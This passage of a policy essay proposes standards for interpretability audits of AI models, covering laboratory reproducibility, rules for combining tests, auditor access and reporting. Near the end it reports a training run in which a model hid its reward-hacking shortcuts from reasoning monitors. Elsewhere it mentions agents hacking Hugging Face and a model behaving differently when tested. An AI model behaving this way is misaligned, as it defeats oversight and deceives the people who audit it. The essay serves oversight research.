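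Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the conflicting explanations. They identified further structure in the networks and tested their own explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. An explanation that leaves out something important yields only a low minimum. This is a stronger test than asking whether two analysts agree, because it compares the explanation with the network itself.

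An auditor is unlikely to have that option, because the networks were tiny and had one exactly defined task, and nobody can yet write such a proof for a shopping adviser. A regulator also can't wait for a third research team. If two auditors might examine the same model, the standard has to set the same claim, test inputs and measure for both before they start.

### Measuring agreement between laboratories

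Chemists and engineers have a vocabulary for this problem in ISO 5725. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), divides accuracy into trueness, how close the average of many results is to the true value, and precision, how close the results are to one another. It then defines two extremes of precision:

| Term | What stays the same | What changes |
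|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Method, test item, laboratory, operator and equipment, within a short time | Nothing that anyone controls |
| Reproducibility | Method and test item | Laboratory, operator and equipment |

By these definitions, nobody could yet measure reproducibility across Mahale's analysts, because they used different settings, and settings are part of the method. "Circuit discovery" is a family of methods. A trial between laboratories means little until a method's developer has written down every setting that can change the conclusion, or a rule for choosing it.

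The statistical model behind ISO 5725 treats each result as a sum:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is one laboratory's consistent tendency to read high or low, and e is the random error in a single run. The spread between laboratories combines the last two. If s_r is the standard deviation of repeated runs in one laboratory and s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' tendencies, then

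s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²)

A trial for the shopping claim could use five laboratories and 24 test models, half with planted preferences of different strengths and half clean. The organiser would send each laboratory the written procedure and copies of the models labelled only with code numbers. Each laboratory would run the procedure three times on every model, with fresh prompts and seeds, for a total of 360 runs across the trial. It would report a verdict and an estimate of the preference in percentage points. Interpretability has an advantage over chemistry here because copies of a model's weights are exactly identical, while two samples from one jar of powder may differ.

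Suppose the trial gives s_r = 1.5 points and s_L = 2 points, so s_R is 2.5 points. If errors are normally distributed, two results should differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time. That is 4.2 points within one laboratory and 7 points between two. One laboratory could report a preference of 7 points and another 13 for the same copy of model A, without either making a mistake. Because the claim has a cut-off of 10 points, the first laboratory would clear the adviser and the second would not.

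Part 1 of ISO 5725 applies only to results on a continuous scale, so it covers the estimates but not the verdicts. For the verdicts, the organiser can report how often two laboratories agree and use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement.

Trials like this also show which results are too close to a cut-off to rely on. In one laboratory test for skin allergy, a chemical counts as positive if it uses up more than 6.38% of two small protein fragments. OECD's *Impact of borderline results on the performances of the 2o3 Defined Approach* (2025) used a validation study with 24 chemicals and three laboratories to estimate the range around that cut-off in which results are unreliable. The range differed between laboratories, from 5.49–7.42% in the most consistent to 4.54–9.08% in the least, and averaged 4.95–8.32%. Under an earlier guideline, laboratories had to repeat any result between 3%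 and 10%, but nobody could establish where those numbers came from. In routine testing at the chemical company BASF, 16% of chemicals fell in the old range and only 5% in the new one. Basing the borderline range on data can therefore greatly reduce repeat testing as well as identify doubtful results.

Accuracy requires more than precision, because laboratories that follow the same flawed procedure, like the original one for OLMo-3, will agree on the same wrong number. The organiser can detect this with the planted models in the trial, by comparing the average result with the strength that was planted. Checking the result with a different method, which has different weaknesses, is another safeguard.

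### Fixed rules for combining imperfect tests

Toxicologists have worked out in detail how to combine methods when none is good enough alone. A skin sensitiser is a substance that causes an allergic response after repeated contact. Laboratories used to identify sensitisers on guinea pigs and mice. The non-animal tests each cover one step in the development of the allergy, and regulators don't consider any of the three below sufficient by itself:

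| Test | What it detects |
|---|---|
| DPRA | Whether the chemical binds to fragments of protein |
| KeratinoSens | Whether it triggers a defence response in skin cells |
| h-CLAT | Whether it activates cells that stand in for part of the immune system |

Test Guideline 497, first published as the OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), combines the three tests by a "2 out of 3" rule. The laboratory runs any two tests and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it runs the third and follows the majority. The rule doesn't allow expert judgement, so a company can't explain away an unwelcome result.

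The third possible outcome is "inconclusive", which the laboratory reports when one test's result is borderline, and therefore uncertain, and the other two tests disagree. Some results outside a test's reliable range are treated the same way. The h-CLAT misses many chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water, so a negative result for one of these carries little weight, although a positive one still counts. An interpretability standard could copy this asymmetry. If a tool reads only the few attention heads in model B, its failure to find a preference should not count as a vote, but any preference it finds deserves attention.

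The rule gave a conclusive result for 134 of 168 chemicals. Among those, it correctly identified 89 of the 108 sensitisers and 22 of the 26 non-sensitisers, as classified by the mouse test. The other 34 chemicals, about a fifth of the total, were inconclusive, which is a realistic share for a rule that allows inconclusive results.

#### Why three tests gained less than expected

OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) gives figures for each test, which makes it possible to check how much the combination added. With borderline results included, the three tests found 70%, 71% and 81% of sensitisers. If their misses were independent, at least two of the three would be right for

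p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 83%

of sensitisers. The actual figure was 74%, well below the best single test. The tests tend to miss the same chemicals.

Fat-soluble chemicals are part of the reason. For these, the share of sensitisers found fell by 17 to 29% in the three laboratory tests, compared with 1 to 5% for software that predicts allergy from chemical structure. The OECD experts also found signs that the mouse test raises more false alarms for such chemicals, so some of the sensitisers that the other methods appeared to miss may not be sensitisers. Similarly, when every interpretability method misses the planted preference in the same test model, testers should swap company names to check that the model really has the preference.

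A majority vote can also overrule the one test that works. The reference set included 29 chemicals that cause allergy only after the body or the air has changed them. Not counting uncertain results, the h-CLAT missed one of these, the DPRA missed seven and KeratinoSens missed nine. The 2 out of 3 rule missed four and was inconclusive for six. A majority vote on model B would fail in the same way if only one of three methods can read state-space layers.

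### Two methods on model B

The method that failed its qualification test on model B missed 8 of 29 planted preferences. Suppose a second method misses 7 of the same 29. The auditor proposes to use both and report favouritism if either finds it, so a preference goes undetected only if both methods miss it.

If the misses are independent, the expected share that both miss is

8/29 × 7/29 ≈ 7%

or about two models out of 29. That would be inside the 10% limit in the shopping claim, and the pair looks like a success. But suppose the testers compare the two lists of misses and find six models on both. Then the pair misses 6/29, or 21%, and the second method has barely improved on the first.

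Testers cannot distinguish these cases using only the two methods' separate detection rates. With 8 and 7 misses out of 29, the methods could share anywhere from zero to seven misses, or 0% to 24% of the preferences tested. To find the overlap, the testers have to run both methods on the same models. If the methods were independent, six or more shared misses would happen by chance only about once in 2,600 trials, so even a small test can reveal a strong overlap. A small test is less able to show that the pair works well. If both methods missed the same two of the 29 preferences and no others in common, the testers could claim with 95% confidence only that the pair finds at least 80% of such preferences.

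When two methods miss the same problem, there is usually a cause the auditor can look for. Both might use the same test chats, none of which triggers the behaviour, or both might read the same layers. Two probes trained on the same examples may be little better than one. The auditor will probably gain more by pairing an internal method with a behavioural one or a search of the training data, although even these pairs could miss a preference that depends on a rare trigger.

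False alarms add up when either method can raise one. If each method wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and the false alarms are independent, the pair flags

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

With five methods the figure is 23%, and with ten it is 40%. An auditor who keeps adding methods will eventually accuse most honest developers. Requiring both methods to agree has the opposite effect:

| Rule for reporting a preference | Missed, if misses are independent | Missed, if six are shared | False alarms, if independent |
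|---|---|---|---|
| First method alone | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| Either method | 7% | 21% | 10% |
| Both methods | 45% | 31% | 0.25% |

None of these rules meets both limits in the shopping claim, which allow 10% misses and 5% false alarms. To use the "either" rule, the testers would need methods with false alarm rates of about 2.5% each. Proving that rate for each method separately takes 119 clean controls without an alarm. Testing the pair directly takes only the usual 59, and the testers don't have to assume that the false alarms are independent.

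### What to do when methods disagree

The auditor should write down the rule for combining results from different methods before seeing those results, as in Guideline 497. Otherwise, if one method finds favouritism in the adviser and another finds none, the auditor can choose which to believe, and has a reason to choose the second because the developer is paying for the audit and would prefer that result.

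The right rule depends on the claim. When the developer wants to show that a preference is absent, a missed preference costs shoppers money, while a false alarm means some extra investigation for the developer. The standard should therefore let any positive result from a qualified method block the claim for the time being. That result doesn't prove favouritism, so the auditor should follow it up with a more specific test, such as swapping company names in the kind of chat that produced the result. If the swap shifts the recommendation by 10 points or more, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the auditor still needs to find out what the method detected, which might be a harmless preference for long warranties.

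Disagreement between analyses is a reason to claim less about which mechanism causes a behaviour. If one analysis places the cause of favouritism in early layers and another in late layers, the auditor can still report the favouritism, provided that behavioural tests support it. The auditor can explain the cause later, since the marketplace can decide not to launch without knowing which layers are responsible.

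Some disagreements will remain unexplained when the audit ends. The standard should then require an "inconclusive" result and specify its consequences. If an inconclusive audit counted as a pass, a developer would gain by adding a weak method that disagreed with a good one. Treating every inconclusive audit as a failure would be too harsh, at least while methods are this immature. The developer should instead have to supply other evidence or accept limits on the model's use, just as it would if no method had qualified.

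A strict auditor who uses several methods will report more inconclusive results than a lax one who uses a single method, and developers may prefer the lax one. The standard can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum number of methods for each kind of claim, based on tests on planted models. For a conventional transformer like model A, one well-qualified method may be enough to support the shopping claim. For model B, two methods with 8 and 7 misses are not enough, and a third would help only if it found some of the preferences that both had missed.

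**Illustrative clause (the author's own wording):**

> The auditor shall fix in advance every setting that could change the conclusion. Where competent analysts could defend different settings, the auditor shall run a representative set of them, approved by an independent tester, and report how often each conclusion occurs. The auditor shall not present an explanation as established unless the most common conclusion reaches a share the regulator set beforehand and an equal number of randomly chosen components does clearly worse. An auditor who relies on several methods shall fix the rule for combining them before the audit. An independent tester shall qualify the combination on one shared set of test models and report how many planted properties every method missed and how many clean controls at least one method flagged. The auditor shall not count a null result from a method outside its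 validated range towards a claim of absence. If any qualified method or defensible setting finds the property, the auditor shall not report it as absent until follow-up tests have explained the finding. If the disagreement remains, the auditor shall report the result as inconclusive, and the regulator shall not treat it as a pass.

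## What auditors need to see and how they should report limits

To assess model B, an auditor needs a method that finds the preferences the first two methods missed. The auditor can try such a method only if the developer provides the access it requires. A probe needs activations, for example, and a search for the source of a preference needs the training data. A standard therefore has to cover both access and what auditors should write when their access or methods fall short.

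### What each method needs

| Task | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, such as swapping company names | Outputs, in large numbers |
| Review of written reasoning | Outputs, with the full reasoning instead of a summary |
| Probes | Activations at the chosen layers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from one place over a large body of text |
| Activation patching and circuit discovery | The ability to change activations during a run as well as read them |
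| Attribution patching | Activations and gradients |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Activations or weights from both versions |
| Tracing where a behaviour came from | Training data |
| Qualifying any method | The ability to train test variants of the model |

A drafter could easily forget the last row, but a tester needs to be able to train variants of model B to measure how often any method works on it, no matter how many activations the developer shares.

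The standard should define access by what the auditor may do, instead of listing components such as attention heads. A right to read any intermediate value, change it and continue the run would cover both models, including model B's running summaries and its router's choices.

Without such a right of access, a developer can choose the audit method even when the standard sets only a performance requirement. Suppose the standard accepts any method that finds 90% of planted preferences, but the developer offers only a chat window. The auditor can then only run behavioural tests or read whatever reasoning the window shows. An auditor with one method also can't discover its blind spots during an audit. Mahran proves that an observer who can't tell two things apart can't learn this by looking at each of them separately, and needs another observer who can. In a qualification test, the tester's list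 of planted preferences shows what the method missed, but a real audit has no such list, so the auditor needs a second method.

### How much deeper access helps

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied almost entirely on outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so testing misses failures with rare triggers. With gradients, an auditor can search directly for inputs that cause harm, and can train the model further to reveal dormant abilities.

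Their example of what interpretability adds now looks too optimistic. They wrote that if a classifier couldn't tell from a model's internal state whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any set of test chats. But the classifier may be too weak to detect this information. Their more modest conclusion, that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had, has held up better.

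Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's activations helps. They trained small classifiers to detect lies by four language models, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the average score was 0.90. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised it to 0.98, and with those activations but only 100 transcripts, it was 0.92. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. However, classifiers with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one of those other kinds, deeper access made the scores slightly worse.

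Access mattered much less when the task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups, because the outputs already show the difference. Simple favouritism in the shopping adviser is a similar problem, so an auditor looking for it would gain more from extra chats than from activations, but this isn't true of favouritism with an unknown trigger.

### Access levels and assurance levels

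Under the EU Code of Practice, evaluators get activations and gradients only "as appropriate". To make this more concrete, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) and matched each level to a phrase in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model (cumulative) | Matching phrase in the Code |
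|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over sampling, and further training on the evaluator's own data | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, and further training towards a custom objective | "More innovative" |

The levels also cover the information and time evaluators get. Evaluators would have at least the Code's 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Some outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than a week.

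This scheme is awkward for interpretability because auditors get full access to activations only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3 access on a closed model. A drafter doesn't have to accept their matching, since the Code itself lists activations and gradients among the things an evaluator may need.

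*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) grades how much confidence an audit of a whole company can provide.

| Level | Typical access (cumulative) | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs, written reasoning and token scores | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
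| AAL-3, high | All internals, training data and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Comprehensive interpretability work appears only at AAL-3, which the paper suggested might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

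Neither scale measures whether a method works. The better of the two methods tested on model B missed 7 of 29 planted preferences. An auditor with every form of access in AL3 could run that method and still be unable to support the shopping claim. The standard can require a minimum access level for an audit, but the auditor's conclusion should depend on the method's measured performance.

### Security objections and safeguards

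Developers' strongest objection to wider access is that someone could steal the model. Evaluators can also sometimes work out parts of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may let them reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising evaluators takes up staff time.

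These are good reasons not to hand over a copy of the weights, but auditors rarely need one. They can send code to the developer's servers and receive the results, or work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 experts into nuclear facilities. They point out that a developer's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors bound by contract. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time, so they focused on securing remote evaluation.

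One remote option is a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory. In November, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) described a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts inside an enclave. Each side checked a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave before sending in its secrets. The evaluators got aggregate scores without seeing the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts. The guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot Google owned the model and was also the cloud provider, so the evaluators had to trust it more than they would a neutral host.

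An interpretability audit would also have to run code inside the enclave to read activations, which the pilot didn't need for its benchmark scores. Evaluators can first write that code using a mock version of the model. For model B, the mock would need the same state-space layers and experts, or code that worked on it might fail silently on the real model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place. A standard could narrow that gap by requiring developers who refuse one form of access on security grounds to offer another that supports the same analysis.

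### What the report should contain

Developers may also want control over what auditors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications, out of concern for trade secrets. A standard should therefore fix the contents of the report before anyone negotiates a contract. Here is what the report on model A might contain, with invented entries:

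| Part of the report | Entry for the shopping adviser on model A |
|---|---|
| Claim | No learned preference of 10 points or more for one company's products, in release 3.2, in English chats of up to 20 turns |
| Access | Activations and gradients at every layer, through the developer's servers |
| Method and settings | A probe at layers 12 to 20; software version, seeds and cut-off fixed before the audit |
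| Validated range | Conventional transformers with 7 to 70 billion parameters, under the conditions in the claim |
| Detection rate | Found 29 of 29 planted preferences: at least 90%, with 95% confidence |
| False alarm rate | No alarms on 59 clean controls: below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Failed or discarded runs | No earlier qualification attempts; three audit runs crashed and the auditor repeated them |
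| Disagreements | One of 20 settings flagged a preference; follow-up tests traced it to long warranties |
| Not examined | Other languages, longer chats and the training data |

Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor make recommendations and give reasons for each exclusion, including any refusal of access. They would give the company's board the full report, and the public could get a summary that the auditor had certified as fair. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, usefully adds guidance on which interpretations of a result are valid and a record of unresolved disputes.

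The "not examined" entry matters because an audit with a narrow scope can be accurate and still miss important problems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US digital rights organisation CDT, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor should also say whether the tested model is the one in use. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems.

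Any redactions need their own entry. In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state at the top which dates they covered and that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They add that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This is more useful than a count of blacked-out lines because it tells readers whether the missing material would have changed the result. Goyal and colleagues also report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

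### "Not detected" and "not assessable"

For model A, the auditor could write, "We did not detect a preference of 10 points or more. In tests, this method found at least 90% of planted preferences of that size, with 95% confidence." For model B, the auditor should write that the claim is "not assessable" and explain why, for example because no method qualified, a positive control failed, or the developer refused access. This differs from an "inconclusive" result, in which qualified methods or defensible settings disagree.

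A short calculation shows why readers need to know which result they have. Let q be the probability, before the audit, that the adviser has a preference, d the method's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. If the method finds nothing, the probability becomes

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model has the preference being tested for, and the method wrongly flags 5% of models without it. If the method detects the preference in 90% of the models that have it, a null result lowers the probability to 1.2%. If the detection rate is 30%, the probability falls only to 7.6%. If it is 5%, the method flags models with and without the preference equally often, so the probability stays at 10%. Without the detection rate, a reader can't tell whether a null result is reassuring or meaningless.

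Financial auditors make a similar distinction under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, when they can't obtain enough evidence (a "limitation of scope"). If the possible effect is material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the effect could be pervasive, the auditor normally disclaims an opinion or, where management imposed the limitation, withdraws if possible. There is no limitation if the auditor can't carry out one procedure but can get the evidence from another. An interpretability standard should adopt that rule too, because it stops an auditor from calling a model "not assessable" just because a favourite method doesn't run on it.

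The auditor's response to a limitation should also depend on its cause. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But ISA 705 reserves an adverse opinion for cases where the auditor has enough evidence and the accounts are wrong. A drafter who wants refusal to count against a developer should therefore write that into the standard. The developer of model B hasn't refused anything, so the auditor has no reason to infer that it is hiding a preference.

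### Model B: when no method qualifies

The regulator still has to decide whether the marketplace may launch the adviser on model B, and it has four main options.

It could rely on behavioural evidence with a wider safety margin. For example, it could allow a launch only if name-swap tests show a shift of less than 5 points, instead of 10, in every product category. These tests work on any architecture and measure what shoppers experience. But a limit on the average shift doesn't rule out rare triggers. If the adviser favours Company X by 40 points in one chat in a thousand, the average shift is only 0.04 points. An auditor would need about 3,000 realistic chats to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and a single biased recommendation would look like any other recommendation. The adviser might also detect the test and show less bias during it.

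A limited opinion would let the auditor certify part of the claim, such as the absence of favouritism in ordinary chats without a trigger, and disclaim the rest. The auditor could still disclose that the better method found 22 of 29 planted preferences and, this time, nothing in the adviser. If the method's false alarm rate is 5%, and natural preferences are as easy to find as planted ones, that result would lower the estimated probability of a hidden preference from 10% to about 3%. Suppressing it because the method failed to qualify would waste useful information. But the marketplace may advertise the adviser as "independently audited" and leave out the exception. If most new models get limited opinions, regulators may also start to treat them as passes.

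Restrictions on use reduce the potential harm even if auditors can't tell whether the preference exists. The marketplace could launch the adviser for cheap products only, and show equivalent products beside each recommendation in random order. The marketplace would also collect far more chats than any auditor could, and these might reveal a trigger. But an honest developer loses revenue because of a gap in the science, and somebody has to enforce the restrictions. The restrictions also suit kettles much better than medicines, where one bad recommendation could do permanent harm.

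Finally, the regulator could require a more inspectable design, which here means launching on model A. This is the only option that produces the evidence needed to support the claim, and it gives developers of unusual architectures a reason to fund methods that work on them. However, it favours designs that researchers already know how to study, even if model B is cheaper and has no preference. If applied as a general rule, it would bring back the bias towards one architecture that a performance requirement is meant to avoid.

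For the shopping adviser, a restricted launch with the stricter behavioural test seems the most reasonable choice, because shoppers can return a kettle and the marketplace can withdraw the adviser. For an adviser on medicines, the regulator should insist on model A, since a model with a qualified method is already available. Without model A, the regulator would have to weigh the adviser's benefits against a risk that nobody could measure. Whichever option the regulator chooses, the auditor should still report the full claim as "not assessable", because a decision to accept the risk adds no evidence about the model.

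**Illustrative clause (the author's own wording):**

> The developer shall let the auditor read and change any intermediate value in the model, compute gradients, and train test variants whenever a method that could support the claim requires it. The developer need not release a copy of the weights. If it refuses a form of access on security grounds, it shall offer another that supports the same analysis. The auditor shall report the claim, the access received, the method and its settings, its validated range, its detection and false alarm rates, all failed or discarded runs, any disagreements, anything not examined, and whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The auditor may write "not detected" only if a qualified method found nothing within its validated range and every positive control passed, and shall give the detection rate in the same sentence. If no method qualifies, a control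 fails, or the developer withholds access, the auditor shall write "not assessable" and state the reason, unless an alternative supplies the evidence. The regulator shall not treat "not assessable" as a pass. It may allow restricted use based on other evidence, and shall publish its reasons.

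## Keeping the standard current and hard to game

The auditor's statement about model A, that the method finds at least 90% of planted preferences, applies to one version of the method and one kind of model. It can stop being true when the developer retrains the adviser, changes a layer, or trains the model in a way that hides what the method looks for. A standard has to keep up with such changes without requiring new legislation each time.

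### Three texts that change at different speeds

The drafter can divide the rules by how quickly they go out of date. For the shopping adviser, with rough timings:

| Text | Content | Who changes it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The goal: advisers must not secretly favour one company's products | Legislature | Every decade or so |
| Standard | How well a method must perform, how testers measure this, and what auditors may conclude | Standards body or regulator | Every few years |
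| Public register | Which methods have qualified, and for what | Register keeper | Within weeks |

An invented register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Favouritism probe, version 2.1, with its settings |
| Claim | Preferences of at least 10 points for one company's products |
| Validated range | Conventional transformers with 7 to 70 billion parameters; English chats of up to 20 turns; layers 12 to 20 |
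| Results | Found 29 of 29 planted preferences; no alarms on 59 clean controls |
| Failed tests | Model B: found 21 of 29 |
| Expires | After 12 months, or sooner if a listed change occurs |

An expiry date on a method's register entry means that anyone who wants to keep using the method has to show that it still works. Without one, the method stays on the register until somebody proves that it no longer works, and few people have a reason to pay for that proof. Listing failed tests saves other auditors from repeating them and stops a vendor from quietly retrying until it passes.

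### Small aircraft

US rules for small aircraft, in 14 CFR Part 23, have had a similar structure since August 2017. The older rules sorted planes by weight and engine type, because heavier planes used to be more complex. Then manufacturers began building light planes that were fast and complicated, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened the rules to cover them. Some of the stricter rules then applied to simple planes too, as the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains. An audit rule that sorted AI models by parameter count could go wrong in the same way.

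The FAA replaced the design instructions with required results. According to *Aviation Certification* (2020), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the FAA condensed 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments into one, which requires markings to be conspicuous and to indicate their function clearly. The redrafting took a decade, according to *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance*, by the pilots' association AOPA.

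The technical detail is now in standards from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. The FAA reviews them and lists those it accepts. Following these standards is "one means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, so a manufacturer can propose its own method or use the old prescriptive rules.

The current list, FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on 18 November. FAA rewrites some paragraphs before accepting a standard and limits some methods to certain aircraft, such as a set of simplified load calculations that applies only to low-speed planes with at most six passenger seats. According to a footnote, the list is for traditional designs, and novel ones need separate evaluation. FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) specifies that FAA accepts only named revisions of each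 standard, so a new edition isn't approved automatically. An interpretability register could copy these practices, but it would also need expiry dates, which FAA's entries don't have.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU divides the work in a similar way for harmonised standards, which give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. Standards bodies write the standards, and the European Commission decides which to accept and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. The first for high-risk AI is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

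The presumption gives companies legal certainty, but attaching it to an interpretability method would be risky. If researchers discovered a blind spot, developers could keep relying on the method until the Commission restricted or withdrew the reference. A harmonised standard should therefore contain the performance requirement and the rules for qualifying methods, and the presumption should apply only while the method's register entry is current and covers the model.

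### How a register becomes a prescribed method

A register of accepted methods is supposed to leave applicants free to propose others, but slow approval can discourage them from doing so. FAA accepted a first set of ASTM standards in 2018 but neither accepted nor rejected any more until September 2020, by which time ASTM had published four updates. One applicant told GAO that full approval of its own method took two years. A manufacturer in a hurry would have had good reason to use a method already on the list. Some FAA staff also compared proposals with the old prescriptive rules because they worried about missing something.

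FAA has since fixed part of this. GAO reports that FAA published a table linking each rule to the relevant standards, wrote review procedures, and by March 2025 had reduced approval times. But so few aircraft approved under the new rules were in service that FAA could not yet analyse their safety record. Part 23 is therefore good evidence that regulators can run such a system, though it provides little so far on whether the system makes planes safer.

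A law can also favour listed standards openly. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of certain biometric systems may assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards, but otherwise need a notified body to do it. If an interpretability register worked like this, most developers would choose a listed method even where an unlisted one was better.

The most important safeguard is a deadline for the register keeper to decide on a new method, say 60 days after receiving its test results. Developers would then have less reason to settle for an old one. Listed and unlisted methods should face the same test and pass mark, and auditors should be able to report a method's results as tentative while a decision is pending. The keeper should publish how many audits use each method. If nearly all of them use the same one, the keeper could pay for trials of alternatives.

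### When a method has to qualify again

An expiry date deals with gradual change. Some events should suspend an entry immediately for the model concerned:

| Event | Why the earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new type of layer | The method may have nothing to read there |
| Changed normalisation | Components' contributions may no longer add up, as on OLMo-3 |
| A new number of experts or a new routing rule | The test chats may reach different experts |
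| Further training | The model may represent the preference differently |
| A new tool version or new settings | The auditor is no longer using the method that passed |
| Use in a new language or a longer chat | The conditions fall outside the validated range |
| A confirmed miss in a real audit | The true detection rate may be lower than the test suggested |

Further training is the easiest of these to overlook because the architecture stays the same. But an AI governance expert cited in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* noted that fine-tuned models can behave very differently from the models they came from. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* calls supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, a "high leverage place" to change Gemini's safety and behaviour.

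If every small update required 88 new test models, developers would either update less often or ignore the rule. The drafter therefore has to define which changes are "material". Google, for example, carried out a full safety review of Gemini's Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. That phrase sets no numeric threshold, so a developer with a deadline could interpret it in its own favor.

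Aviation law has a more useful definition of a significant change. Under 14 CFR 21.101, a change to an aircraft is automatically significant if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. An interpretability standard could require each register entry to list the method's assumptions, such as "the stream is a plain sum of the components' outputs". Any change that breaks a listed assumption would then be material, even if the release notes made it look minor.

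For other changes, the tester could run a short comparison. They would plant a 10-point preference in the new version, confirm its strength by swapping company names, and compare the method's estimate with its estimate on the version that qualified. In the invented trial of five laboratories, two results from the same laboratory differed by less than 4.2 points 95% of the time. A bigger shift is probably real, so 4.2 points is a reasonable threshold, though it would still flag about 5% of harmless updates. Halving it to 2.1 points would catch smaller changes but flag about a third of harmless updates, which might be acceptable for a model that advises on medicines.

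Each update should be compared with the last version that qualified. Otherwise, five updates that each shift the estimate by 3 points in the same direction could move it by 15 points without triggering a new test.

### When a measure becomes a training target

A developer can make a method unreliable without intending to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

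| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's output | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A reviewer who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer. Even someone who read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end, because the model did not mention the rest.

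In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. This was a small run, separate from any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

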